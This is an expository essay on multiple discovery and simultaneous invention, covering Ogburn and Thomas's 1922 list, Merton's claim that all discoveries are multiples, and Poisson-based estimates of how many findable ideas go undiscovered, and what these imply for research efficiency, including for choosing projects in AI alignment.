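# Multiple discovery and simultaneous invention as evidence about research efficiency

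## What multiple discoveries are and what they are taken to show

A multiple discovery, or multiple for short, is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. The best-known case is the theory of natural selection. Charles Darwin described the theory in an unpublished essay in 1844. In June 1858 he received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, who had arrived at much the same idea on his own. Darwin's friends presented writings by both men to the Linnean Society of London that July, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the following year.

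A discovery is a multiple when different people make it independently. They need not work at the same time. In some cases, the later discoverer worked decades after the earlier one, unaware of the first discovery.

A singleton is a discovery made by only one person or team. The grade of a multiple is the number of its independent discoverers, so natural selection is a doublet (grade two) and a discovery with three independent discoverers is a triplet. A nullton, a term from the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, is a discovery that somebody could have made in a given period but nobody did.

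Nulltons leave no papers or patents, so nobody can count them directly. But they matter a great deal to research efficiency, which is what people want to learn about from multiples. Research efficiency here means the share of findable good ideas that a field finds, and how soon it finds them. A field could produce multiples every year and still be inefficient if it kept finding easy ideas twice while missing many good ones.

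### The list of 1922

People noticed multiples long before anyone studied them. In *English Men of Science*, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton cited the planet Neptune, whose existence Le Verrier and Adams had each deduced from theory, and called simultaneous discovery "notoriously frequent" among patented inventions. He concluded that few discoveries belong wholly to one man. In 1917 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber added more cases. The right to the telephone had depended on the few hours between Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's filings, and two men had liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877.

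The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas turned such anecdotes into a catalogue. Their 1922 article, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", lists 148 discoveries and inventions with two or more independent claimants. Ogburn (1922), in *Social Change*, reprinted the list and explained how they had made it. Thomas had been collecting the cases, and the two drew on histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, electricity, physiology, biology, psychology and practical invention. Nearly everything in it dates from the last few centuries. A few entries, with the dates that Ogburn prints:

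| Discovery | Independent discoverers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | Galileo, Fabricius, Scheiner, Harriot (all 1611) | 4 |
| Calculus | Newton (1671), Leibniz (1676) | 2 |
| Solution of the three-body problem | Clairaut, Euler, d'Alembert (all 1747) | 3 |
| Conservation of energy | Mayer (1843), Joule, Helmholtz, Colding, Thomson (all 1847) | 5 |
| Natural selection | Darwin, Wallace (both 1858) | 2 |
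| Some laws of heredity | Mendel (1865), de Vries, Correns, Tschermak (all 1900) | 4 |

Ogburn acknowledged weaknesses in the list. Where historians disagreed, he and Thomas followed the most common account. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and Harvey's in 1616 seemed too different, but they kept some other doubtful cases and put a question mark beside the name. For the telescope, which has at least eight claimants, they wrote only "claimed by". Historians still argue over many entries.

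Ogburn also anticipated the obvious objection that someone could draw up an equally striking list of inventions made only once. He replied that such a list would mean little, because once an invention is widely known nobody has any occasion to invent it again. This is a fair point, but if publication prevents later reinvention, the fact that something was invented only once is not evidence either way about whether someone else would have invented it.

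Nor can a list of multiples give a rate. Ogburn wanted to demonstrate that multiples were prevalent, and he did not try for a complete count or set his cases against a total number of discoveries. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, makes the objection directly: lists like this one establish that several people can have the same idea, and leave open how often they do. (Researchers who have since looked at whole bodies of papers or patents mostly put the figure at a few per cent or less.)

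Ogburn concluded from the list that inventions depend on the stock of existing knowledge and tools, which he called the cultural base. Most of what goes into an invention is old. The telegraph used electricity, coils and batteries that people already had, and even its code had forerunners in the alphabet and in signalling. The aeroplane could not be built until there was an engine that was both light and powerful. Need alone cannot supply the missing parts. Earlier societies wanted to stop their babies dying at least as much as modern ones do, but they still lacked the medicine. Every generation has a few people of great ability, so a flood of new inventions does not require people to have become cleverer. On this view, the cultural base is what changes from century to century, and when it contains all the elements of an invention, somebody will put them together.

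Ogburn thought it probable that *some* inventions are inevitable, which is a weaker claim than the usual summary of his view, that inventions become inevitable once their cultural elements exist. Given the boat and the steam engine, for example, he thought someone was very likely to combine them. But he also thought that people had very probably invented the wheel only once, and he admitted that rolling logs and domesticated animals did not explain why. He answered that a fuller account of the surrounding culture would explain it. That may be true, but whenever an invention fails to appear, one can say that some element must have been missing. Unless someone has listed the full set of elements in advance, no case can count against the theory.

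### Merton's stronger claim

Ogburn had treated singletons as having little significance. The American sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He asked why singletons happen, rather than the usual question of why multiples do, and called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even the ones that look like singletons.

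Merton thought that many singletons, discoveries with one discoverer, are multiples "in principle" because others were on the way to the same discovery and stopped when the first person published. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts among Merton's more plausible arguments one from the way scientists behave. They worry a great deal about priority, which makes sense only if they believe that someone else is about to make the same discovery. The work of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, offers a different sort of evidence. Many of his findings remained unknown after his death, so other scientists had no reason to stop working on the same problems, and they made the discoveries again.

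Cavendish is better evidence than scientists' fear of being beaten. That fear shows what scientists expect, and they may expect to be beaten only on famous problems that everybody is working on. Merton seems to have seen how hard his claim would be to refute. He called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014).

The claim still has defenders, who now have much larger datasets. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) uses more than 40 million journal articles to look for papers that independently displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cite the new work in place of the old. It concludes that breakthroughs typically come as multiples. But its test is whether papers play the same role in the later literature, which is looser than whether they contain the same discovery.

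Two years after the first paper, Merton stated the conditions more exactly in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable when both the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Ogburn's cultural base covers only the knowledge and tools, and a field can have both while hardly anyone looks at the problem.

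People who cite Merton tend to leave out his caution that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many people, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time.

Suppose that ten teams work on a problem and each has an independent 20% chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the chance that two or more succeed, giving a multiple, is about 62%. If only two teams work on it, with the same difficulty and state of knowledge, the chance of any solution drops to 36% and the chance of a multiple to 4%. A historian who looked only at the first situation would see a string of multiples and might well call the solution inevitable, even though much of that inevitability came from the number of teams.

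This was a practical matter for Merton, who was writing when funders worried about wasteful duplication. Funding only one team per problem can leave hard problems unsolved for years, even though it seems to save money. He also pointed out that a published discovery can go unnoticed until somebody makes it again, as happened with Mendel's work on heredity. A second discovery makes it more likely that other scientists will hear of the idea.

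### Three explanations of multiples

Ogburn and Merton both explain multiple discoveries mainly by the state of knowledge. On this explanation, once the parts of an idea are available, anyone with the right training can combine them, and it hardly matters who does. If that is correct, good ideas should rarely go undiscovered for long.

An older explanation is that discoveries depend on a few rare geniuses, so the early death of one could delay a discovery for generations.

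The remaining possible explanation is chance. If many people make many attempts, each with a small probability of success, luck alone will give some ideas two discoverers, some one and some none. Multiples would then occur even if no discovery were inevitable.

Merton thought that genius and the state of knowledge could both help explain discovery. He defined a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually make, though it would take a group of them, each contributing a part. He noted in support that undeniably great scientists have been involved in many multiples. On this view nobody is indispensable, but a group of ordinary scientists may take much longer to do what one exceptional scientist would have done.

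### From multiples to research efficiency

The argument from multiple discoveries to a conclusion about how well science finds ideas has five steps. People seldom write out all five, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Many discoveries are multiples. The next section checks whether the listed cases really are the same discovery made independently, and the section on measured rates asks how common multiples are.
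2. So several people were close to each idea, including the ideas that only one person published. The estimates of how many ideas nobody finds put this to the test.
3. So losing one discoverer costs little time. The evidence on how long a missed idea waits bears on this directly.
4. So a field finds its good ideas soon. This depends on researchers spreading themselves over the good ideas, and the section on crowding looks at why they often do not.
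5. So an idea that nobody has worked on is probably either bad or already taken. The sections on machine learning and on unworked alignment ideas deal with this conclusion.

The argument depends mostly on the move from the first step to the second. If Darwin had died in 1857, Wallace would still have written his essay, and natural selection would have reached print at about the same time. But the same is true of every close-run multiple, because a case is listed only if it had a second discoverer. We can't infer anything from these cases about discoveries with only one known discoverer. Applying the conclusion to all discoveries requires assuming that the singletons had a runner-up too, which is Merton's hypothesis again, and then extending that assumption to ideas that no one has discovered.

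Clancy asks whether someone else would have discovered relativity if Albert Einstein had died in childhood, and how quickly. The timing matters for research efficiency because even an idea that is certain to be discovered eventually can arrive thirty years late.

The last step has a practical use in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. A researcher choosing a project may have an idea, search the literature and find no earlier work on it. Such an idea is called unworked here, whether or not earlier work exists, and it could take months to try out. If all five steps hold, the empty search is a reason for doubt, and the researcher should suspect a hidden flaw or a paper that the search missed. If one of the steps fails, the idea may be missing from the literature because too few people have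 looked in that direction, which is the condition that Merton attached to inevitability in 1963.

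## Whether the listed cases are the same discovery, made independently

Ogburn and Thomas credited five people with discovering the conservation of energy. In a 1959 paper, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn counted twelve. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, raises the number to twenty. All three counts cover the same episode in nineteenth-century physics, but they differ in how much a person must have found to qualify and in how closely anyone has looked at the less famous candidates.

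A case counts as a multiple only if the discoverers found the same thing (sameness) and none of them got it from another (independence). Both conditions are easiest to check by supposing that one of the discoverers had never taken up the subject. Independence means that the others would still have found what they found, and sameness means that their findings would have filled the gap. A case that fails either condition does not support the claim that a field can lose a discoverer without much harm to its progress.

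### How the description changes the count

In the 1880s Gustaf de Laval in Sweden and Charles Parsons in England each built a practical steam turbine, an engine in which moving steam spins a bladed wheel. De Laval let the steam expand all at once in a nozzle and aimed the jet at a single wheel, which had to spin extremely fast. Parsons made the steam expand in small steps through many rows of blades, so that each row took only part of the energy and the shaft could turn more slowly. The two machines count as a doublet if the invention is defined as "a steam turbine", but as two singletons if it is defined as a particular design. Changing the definition therefore changes the share of inventions that are multiples in this tiny sample from 100% to zero.

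The economist Jacob Schmookler raised this kind of objection to the 1922 list in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). An entry may name a whole class of inventions, and its members can differ in exactly the parts that were hard to think of. Edward Constant took up the problem in a 1978 article on steam turbines and Pelton wheels (water wheels that turn when a jet strikes their cup-shaped buckets).

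Describing a discovery more broadly can add people to the list of its discoverers but cannot remove any, because anyone who made the narrower discovery also made the broader one. Describing discoveries loosely is therefore enough to produce a long list of multiple discoveries.

The objection can also go too far, because any discovery becomes unique when described in enough detail. Newton and Leibniz used different notation and reasoning, but few people would call the calculus two different discoveries for that reason. *Multiple Discovery* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, reports the milder criticism that some discoveries, on close inspection, fit the multiple framework more easily than others.

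The economist Don Patinkin proposed a rule for deciding whether cases count as the same discovery. His example was John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, which explained how weak total demand can keep unemployment high. Economists often say that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki had reached the same theory independently. Patinkin (1989), in *Michał Kalecki and the General Theory*, replies that a scientist should get credit for a discovery only if it is part of the "central message" of the work, so that the writings show that the author "really meant it". In an earlier book, Patinkin had applied the rule to Kalecki and to the Stockholm school, a group of Swedish economists. He rejected the claim that either had independently discovered Keynes's theory, because they had mostly worked on different theoretical problems, and even where the problem was similar, their treatment of it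 was not part of their central message.

A later paper, *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, objects that this emphasis on the central message of a particular work neglects the accepted sociological theory of knowledge. The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Patinkin's rule suits the question of who could have replaced Keynes. A passing remark is poor evidence that its author would have changed economics if Keynes had not, because readers may miss it and the author may not see what follows from it. But the rule is too strict for judging how close other economists had come, since a passing remark is fairly good evidence that the idea was within reach.

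### What the discoverers of energy conservation found

The conservation of energy is the principle that energy can change form while the total stays the same. Kuhn chose it as his example of simultaneous discovery, but even he wrote that the pioneers had grasped "essential parts" of the concept, so any two of them may have grasped different parts. In *The Conservation of Energy*, Bowler and Morus (2020) review what several of the pioneers claimed. The period runs from the mid-1820s to the mid-1850s, and physicists began to call the conserved quantity "energy" only late in that period.

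The French engineer Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. He thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, and he reasoned by analogy with a water mill. Water does work by falling to a lower level, and none of it is used up. Carnot argued that caloric likewise does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, and that none of it is used up.

William Robert Grove, a Welsh natural philosopher, demonstrated a chain of effects in lectures at the London Institution. Light caused a chemical change on a photographic plate, which produced an electric current. The current moved a magnetic needle and heated a metal coil, which expanded. The audience could see that one natural force produced another, but not how much of one was needed to produce a given amount of the next.

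James Joule measured that in a paddle-wheel experiment, whose results he gave in 1845. Falling weights turned a paddle in a container of water, and the water grew warmer. Joule calculated that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much motive force as an 890-pound weight acquires in falling one foot. (The modern figure is about 778.) He concluded that heat and motion turn into each other at a fixed rate.

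Carnot's and Joule's published work disagrees on whether an engine uses up heat, so it cannot count as one discovery under any description that covers what happens to the heat. Carnot later changed his mind, but only in manuscripts he never published. Carnot, Joule and Grove all qualify under the description "natural forces can produce one another", as do many of their contemporaries. Joule also qualifies under "a fixed amount of work is equivalent to a fixed amount of heat", but Grove's demonstration does not. The German physician Julius Robert Mayer qualifies under that description too, because he calculated a figure for this equivalence in 1842 from existing data on gases.

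Bowler and Morus also ask whether anyone can discover a generalisation in the way that William Herschel discovered the planet Uranus. Some of the "discoverers" themselves doubted that energy really existed in nature. We can count multiples without settling this, because several people can reach the same theory whether or not it is true. But the comparison with Uranus explains why some entries on the list are safer to count as multiples than others. Two astronomers who point to the same planet have found the same object even if they disagree about what it is, while theories can be compared only through what people say about them.

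### Hints, contacts and shared sources

Oxygen is an object of a kind, but it is still unclear whether Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier made the same discovery, and whether they made it independently. Kuhn discusses the case in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his book on scientific revolutions. Priestley collected the gas but came to regard it as ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists of the time thought burning bodies gave off. Lavoisier eventually understood it as a separate gas, but he may have begun his work after a hint from Priestley.

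Even a very small hint can matter. Galileo built his telescope after hearing that a Dutch spectacle-maker had made one. He worked out the design himself, but unlike the original inventor, he already knew that a solution existed.

The energy pioneers now look less independent than they used to. According to *Kuhn Revisited*, nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work, and Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had recognised. Contact alone does not prove that anyone borrowed the idea. To establish borrowing, a historian has to find out who in each pair had read what, and when.

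The same paper describes a less obvious kind of dependence. The chemist Justus von Liebig had written about a "vital force" in living things that seemed able to perform work. His incoherent account prompted both Mayer and Hermann von Helmholtz to think about where an organism's heat and work come from. If that is right, Mayer and Helmholtz could have worked independently of each other and still have depended on Liebig. Without him, both might have reached the principle later or not at all, so a grade of five does not guarantee five separate chances of success.

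Some shared sources don't weaken the evidence from a multiple discovery. Darwin and Wallace both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population, a famous book that any English naturalist might have read. Ogburn's theory even requires discoverers to share a stock of common knowledge. The evidence is weaker when the shared source is one person's remark or one obscure paper, because the discovery was then less certain to happen than the number of its discoverers suggests.

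### Discoveries cut short

Applying the two tests strictly shortens the list of multiples. Merton thought the true list was far longer than the recorded one, because researchers who see a rival publish first often drop the work and say nothing.

Merton gathered evidence that scientists often find themselves anticipated and dislike it intensely. In the United States, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange worked partly to spare researchers the distress of finishing a manuscript only to learn that someone else had done the work. As early as 1828, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon wrote that every day scientists risked repeating other people's experiments, and that fear of a competitor drove them to work in haste and isolation. A sample of leading American scientists named rivalry as a motive more often than anything except curiosity.

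Merton also thought that scientists and their biographers play down scientists' concern with priority. He suggested that when a biographer says a scientist cared little about priority, there is a reasonable chance that a priority dispute will appear a few pages later. Harvey Cushing wrote that the surgeon W. S. Halsted was indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages later the same book includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. The neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot insisted that he had been the first to recognise one form of goitre, although his eulogist said he never thought of claiming priority.

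These stories make it likely that the published record misses many second discoveries, but they do not establish that nearly every discovery credited to one person was also made by someone else. They also come mostly from eminent people, who tended to work on the problems that attracted the most competition.

In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, Lord Kelvin says he estimated the size of atoms from the kinetic theory of gases and published the result in *Nature*, "quite unaware" that Josef Loschmidt in Vienna and George Stoney had made similar estimates from the same theory. This case passes both tests more clearly than energy conservation does, because the three men estimated much the same thing and Kelvin had not seen the others' work. If he had read Loschmidt first, he would have had much less reason to write his article, and the case would have one fewer discoverer.

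Suppose that every discovery has a runner-up, who would succeed on average five years after the first discoverer, with the same chance of success in each month of work. Runners-up hear of the first result after six months and stop. Only those who succeed before then make a second discovery, and their share is 1 − e^(−0.5/5), or about 10%. About nine discoveries in ten would look like singletons, even though every one had a runner-up, as Merton claimed.

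Suppose instead that half of all discoveries have no runner-up, and that the other half have one who is 2.5 years behind on average. The recorded share of multiples is then ½ × (1 − e^(−0.5/2.5)), or about 9%. Nobody could use a list of multiples to tell these two situations apart. Yet losing a discoverer delays the discovery by five years on average in the first situation, while in the second there is an even chance that nobody else would ever have made it.

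The two situations would produce different recorded shares of multiples if news travelled slowly. If runners-up took ten years to hear of the first result, the share would be about 86% in the first situation and 49% in the second. The best tests of Merton's claim are therefore results that went unread for a long time while other people were working in the same field. If many such results went unread for decades and nobody made them again, that would count against his claim. Cavendish's rediscovered findings are a test of this sort, and they favour Merton. But a finding in a dead man's papers is much easier to recognise if somebody else has since become famous for it, so findings that nobody has made since may have been missed.

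Another test would start from a random sample of singletons. For each one, historians could search notebooks, grant applications and unpublished drafts written before the discovery was published for signs that someone else was close to making it. Merton's defenders would have to say beforehand how close a runner-up must have been, and set a time limit. Otherwise the claim could never be refuted, since someone might always have made the discovery later.

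### Two opposite biases in any list

Lists of multiples contain too many famous cases. Merton notes that the evidence is in scientists' diaries, letters, notebooks and biographies, and people preserve and study such records mainly when the scientist is important. Priority disputes add more documents. Historians also search for forerunners of great discoveries, as the growing number of energy pioneers illustrates, whereas three people could prove the same minor theorem without anyone comparing their papers. If famous discoveries are multiples more often than ordinary ones, or if people just check them more often, a list will make multiples look more common than they are.

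Second discoveries that were abandoned bias the list in the opposite direction, because researchers who stop work after reading a rival's paper usually leave no record for historians to find.

There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Recording too many famous cases mostly distorts the record of celebrated ideas, while abandonment can affect any idea that two people were pursuing. Abandonment should also hide more duplicated effort when news travels fast, so a field whose members share results within days may record fewer multiples than a slower field with just as much duplication. Searching millions of papers by algorithm, as Li and colleagues do, reduces the dependence on famous cases but still misses abandoned work that was never written up.

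### Sameness for someone choosing a project

Historians assigning credit can argue indefinitely about the right description of a discovery, but a researcher deciding whether to start a project can use a more practical test: whether one team's result would have made the other's unnecessary.

Mayer published a figure for the equivalence of heat and work three years before Joule gave his paddle-wheel results, so on a broad description Mayer had already made the discovery. But he had calculated his figure from existing data on gases, so Joule's direct measurement was still worth making, even for someone who had read Mayer but doubted the calculation. One result can also make another unnecessary without the reverse being true, as when a general proof removes the need for a separate proof of a special case.

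Even a real duplicate can be useful. Merton points out that independent discoveries help to confirm a result, although people have sometimes independently made the same error. Whether the confirmation justifies months of work depends on how much doubt remains about the first result.

The choice of description matters just as much in a literature search. A researcher can make any idea look already studied by describing it broadly enough, or new by describing it narrowly enough. Before searching, it helps to write down what existing finding would make the project pointless, and then to look for it under any name other people might have used.

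## Estimating how many ideas nobody finds

Nulltons leave no record, so any estimate of their number has to come from a statistical model. The method is to count how many discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three and so on, fit a model to those counts, and use it to estimate how many ideas had no discoverer. The counts have all the problems of the lists they come from, and nobody can check the model's estimate for ideas with no discoverer.

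### Price's orchard

The simplest model comes from Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science. Merton and Garfield's *Foreword to Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* calls him the father of scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. In the book's original 1963 edition, Price compared discovery to picking apples. A tree has 1,000 apples, and 1,000 people each reach for one at random without seeing what the others are doing. The apples are the ideas that somebody could find in a given period, and the people are researchers.

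Each person has a 999/1,000 chance of missing a particular apple. The chance that all 1,000 people miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368, so about 368 apples stay on the tree. The chance that exactly one person reaches for it is almost the same, so about another 368 apples have one picker each. That leaves about 264 apples with more than one picker: about 184 with two, 61 with three, 15 with four and 4 with five or more.

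These numbers follow the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance of success. If m is the average number of discoverers per idea, counting the ideas that have none, the share of ideas with exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

and the share with no discoverer is e^(−m). In Price's orchard m is 1. Other values give quite different fields:

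| Discoverers per idea (m) | Ideas nobody finds | Ideas found once | Ideas found more than once | Multiples as a share of all discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

With m at 1, more than a third of the ideas go unfound, even though multiples make up 42% of all discoveries. Duplication looks even more common to the researchers, because 632 of the 1,000 find an idea that somebody else also finds. They would have good reason to worry about priority, and they might well conclude, wrongly, that every good idea gets found.

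The duplication is why so many apples remain. If the 1,000 people had coordinated, they could have taken all 1,000 apples. They took only 632 because the other 368 picks went to apples that somebody else was already taking. In this model, a multiple is as much a sign of wasted effort as of thoroughness in a field.

That does not justify having fewer people search. Merton wanted a way to calculate the best amount of redundancy, meaning enough independent attempts to make a solution about as likely as it can be, but not so many that the last few add almost nothing. In Price's model, where people pick at random, the chance that one more person finds something new equals the share of ideas still unfound, which is 37% when m is 1 and 5% when m is 3. A second thousand people would find about 230 more apples, and a third thousand only about 85.

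Merton regarded singletons as "merely forestalled multiples", in Brooke's paraphrase. In Price's orchard model, however, only one picker reaches for a singleton, so the apple would have gone unpicked if that person had stayed at home.

### What is random about discovery

Chance can affect which ideas researchers find, even though they choose their problems and reason about them rather than picking at random. Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, lists discoveries that people made while looking for something else, including Fleming's discovery of penicillin, and argues that some scientists are better than others at exploiting such accidents. Chance also affects who encounters which problem.

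An informal experiment by the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, retold by Simonton, suggests that encountering a problem can matter more than solving it. On eight occasions, over lunch, Simon asked a colleague who was good at applied mathematics for a single smooth function to fit data that he said followed an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones. Five of the eight found one within minutes, and it was the formula for black-body radiation (the light that a hot body gives off) for which Max Planck had won a Nobel Prize.

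The colleagues had trained long after Planck, so some may have half remembered the formula. Simon had also told them which facts mattered and what kind of answer he wanted. Still, if most competent people can solve a problem once somebody has put it to them in the right form, the rate of discovery may be low mainly because few people ever see the problem in that form. Price's model fits this picture reasonably well, since everybody in it who reaches for an apple gets it, and only the choice of apple is uncertain.

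### Simonton's tests

A list of multiples has no entries below grade two, so one cannot find m by averaging. One way round this is to compare neighbouring grades. Dividing the Poisson formula for triplets by the formula for doublets gives m/3. In an invented list with 200 doublets, 60 triplets and 20 quadruplets, the ratio of triplets to doublets is 0.3, so m is 0.9 and the share of ideas that nobody found is e^(−0.9), or about 41%.

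Simonton tested the Poisson model on real lists in a series of papers. *Abstracts 1-199*, his summaries of his own work, reports that in 1978 the distribution accounted for almost all of the variation in grades in two collections of multiples, Merton's and that of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that individual discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", and that scientific and technical progress is therefore largely indeterminate. He thought this counted equally against the theory of great genius and the theory that discoveries are inevitable.

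In 1979 he tested the three usual explanations of multiples, which are chance, genius and the state of knowledge (*zeitgeist*), using data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He ran two tests on the distribution of grades, one across all fields and one within each discipline, and two on how a scientist's eminence was related to taking part in multiples and to making the discovery first. Chance explained the data best, followed by the state of knowledge, and he combined the explanations into one probabilistic account.

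Testing each discipline separately was a sensible precaution. If discoverers are plentiful in one field and scarce in another, each field may follow a Poisson distribution with its own mean, but the two together will not. The pooled list will have too many high grades for a single Poisson distribution, and its mean will describe neither field.

In a 1986 paper, Simonton found that multiples are less common than either singletons or nulltons, and that an idea has a more than one-in-three chance of being a nullton. In the formula, that puts m below about 1.1, close to its value in Price's orchard.

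These papers are good evidence that an impressive list of multiples can arise without any discovery being inevitable. If a model in which nobody finds a third of the ideas reproduces the list, nobody can use the list to show that few ideas are missed. Simonton's estimate of the number of nulltons has much weaker support. He could compare the model with data at grades two, three and four but not at grade zero, so the estimate holds only if the curve keeps the same shape down to zero.

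The estimate also depends on how complete the list is. Simonton's 1978 paper warned that the number of multiples may be greatly underestimated, particularly those with few discoverers. Doublets are easy to miss because overlooking one of the two discoverers makes the case look like a singleton. If the invented list had missed 100 doublets and no triplets, the true ratio of triplets to doublets would be 60 to 300, m would be 0.6, and the unfound share would be 55% instead of 41%.

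### Communication and later discoverers

Unlike Price's pickers, real researchers hear what others have found. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner built this into a rival model in 1983, a "contagious" Poisson distribution in which each discovery of an idea changes the chance that somebody will discover it again. They proposed that the contagion is negative, so that news of a discovery makes a repeat less likely.

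This could rescue much of Merton's position. Communication cannot lower the chance that an idea is discovered a first time, because until then there is no news of it to spread. It prevents only later discoveries of the same idea. So if Brannigan and Wanner are right, the recorded grades are lower than the same effort would have produced without communication, and fitting a simple Poisson distribution to them will underestimate the chance researchers had of finding each idea and overestimate the number of nulltons.

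Simonton answered in 1986 by comparing the mean of the data with the variance (a measure of spread). The two are equal in a simple Poisson distribution, but negative contagion should make the variance smaller than the mean, because few ideas reach the higher grades. He found them so nearly equal that the rival model made almost the same predictions as the simple one. The contagion in his own data, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's was slightly positive, the opposite of what Brannigan and Wanner needed.

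The reply shows that the lists contain no visible sign of suppression, but another effect could be hiding it. If some ideas are much easier to find than others, the easy ones collect many discoverers and the hard ones collect none, which makes the variance larger than the mean. The standard form of positive contagion and a common model of unequal ease produce exactly the same distribution of counts, so nobody can tell them apart from the grades alone. Historians also raise the variance when they search for forerunners of famous discoveries, as they have done with the conservation of energy. Negative contagion could be lowering the variance while unequal ease and historians' searches raise it, and the result might look like a simple Poisson distribution by accident.

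Communication also affects the timing of multiples. In another 1986 paper, Simonton noted that adding a restriction for communication to the model makes the discoveries roughly simultaneous. Once news of a discovery has spread, nobody repeats the work, so independent discoveries must come close together. Their close dates may therefore reflect only how fast news travelled, though people often take them as a sign that the time was ripe for the idea.

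### Different numbers of missing ideas from the same grades

Simonton himself supplied the best evidence against estimating the number of nulltons from a list of known discoveries. In 1986 he ran six computer simulations of discovery, all based on the same random mechanism. Each was more elaborate than the last, adding complications such as the exhaustion of possible discoveries, the communication of successes and failures, and differences in the probability of success. According to Simonton, the models produced the same distribution of grades for multiples but different numbers of nulltons.

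A small change to the orchard example shows how this can happen. Suppose 500 people pick first, at random. The other 500 then see which apples are gone and pick at random from the rest, still without seeing one another's choices. Because the second group doesn't try to pick apples the first group has taken, about 266 apples remain at the end, compared with 368 in the original version.

The day produces about 166 doublets, 37 triplets and 7 quadruplets. A historian who has only these figures and fits a Poisson distribution to the doublets and triplets gets a mean of about 0.68 and expects about 6 quadruplets, close to the actual 7. From this fit, the historian concludes that 51% of the ideas went unfound, but the true figure is 27%.

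The estimate can just as easily be too low. If a second tree of 1,000 apples stood beside Price's original one and nobody visited it, the grades would not change, because the discoveries would be the same. But 1,368 of the 2,000 ideas, or 68%, would be unfound, and more unvisited trees would raise the figure further. (The section on crowding covers why researchers might leave whole trees alone.) Counting ideas as findable only if someone was looking for them would lower the figure by definition, and it would leave out the missing ideas that people most want to know about.

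Trees that nobody visits are an extreme case, but milder inequality has a similar effect. For the invented list of 200 doublets, 60 triplets and 20 quadruplets, the simple Poisson model predicts only about 14 quadruplets, although a gap of six could be luck in a list of this size. Models that let some ideas be easier to find than others usually use a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra number, r, for how equal the ideas are. A small r means that a few ideas are easy to find and most are very hard.

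The arithmetic is easiest when r is 1, because each grade is then a fixed fraction of the one before. The fraction has to be 0.3 to match the list, since 60 is 0.3 times 200. This predicts 18 quadruplets. Going down the grades, 200 divided by 0.3 gives 667 singletons, and 667 divided by 0.3 gives about 2,220 nulltons. A smaller r fits the quadruplets slightly better still:

| Model, fitted to 200 doublets and 60 triplets | Quadruplets expected (the list has 20) | Ideas found once | Ideas nobody finds |
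|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson: all ideas equally easy | 14 | 444 | 494 |
| Negative binomial, r = 1 | 18 | 667 | 2,220 |
| Negative binomial, r = 0.1 | 20 | 848 | 19,800 |
| Logarithmic series | 20 | 889 | no upper limit |

As r approaches zero, the negative binomial becomes the logarithmic series in the last row. In this series, the number of ideas with k discoverers is proportional to x^k/k, where x is 0.45 for this list. The formula is undefined at k = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, and the number of nulltons grows without limit as r approaches zero.

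So four models that match the doublets and triplets exactly, and the quadruplets closely, put the number of missing ideas at anything from about 500 upwards. A longer list would help rule out the simple Poisson model, but it would do little to distinguish the last two rows, which differ by less than one quadruplet and can differ by any number of nulltons. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified", meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine its value.

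Counting singletons, the discoveries recorded as made only once, would narrow the range of estimates a little, because the models also predict different numbers of them. But publication distorts the evidence most for singletons, because researchers who were working on the same discovery and stopped once it was published are not counted.

### A lower bound from ecology

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. A survey of beetles in a forest will miss some species altogether, and the ecologist wants to know how many. The statistician Anne Chao gave a formula that does not require anyone to know how common each species is. It uses only the number of species that turned up once, f₁, and the number that turned up twice, f₂. The number that the survey missed should be at least

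f₁² / (2 × f₂)

The formula follows from the Poisson distribution. If all ideas are equally easy to find, the number found once is m times the number never found, and the number found twice is m/2 times the number found once. The second relation gives m = 2f₂/f₁, and substituting this into the first gives f₁²/(2f₂) for the number never found. In Price's orchard this is 368²/(2 × 184) = 368, which matches the number of apples nobody picked.

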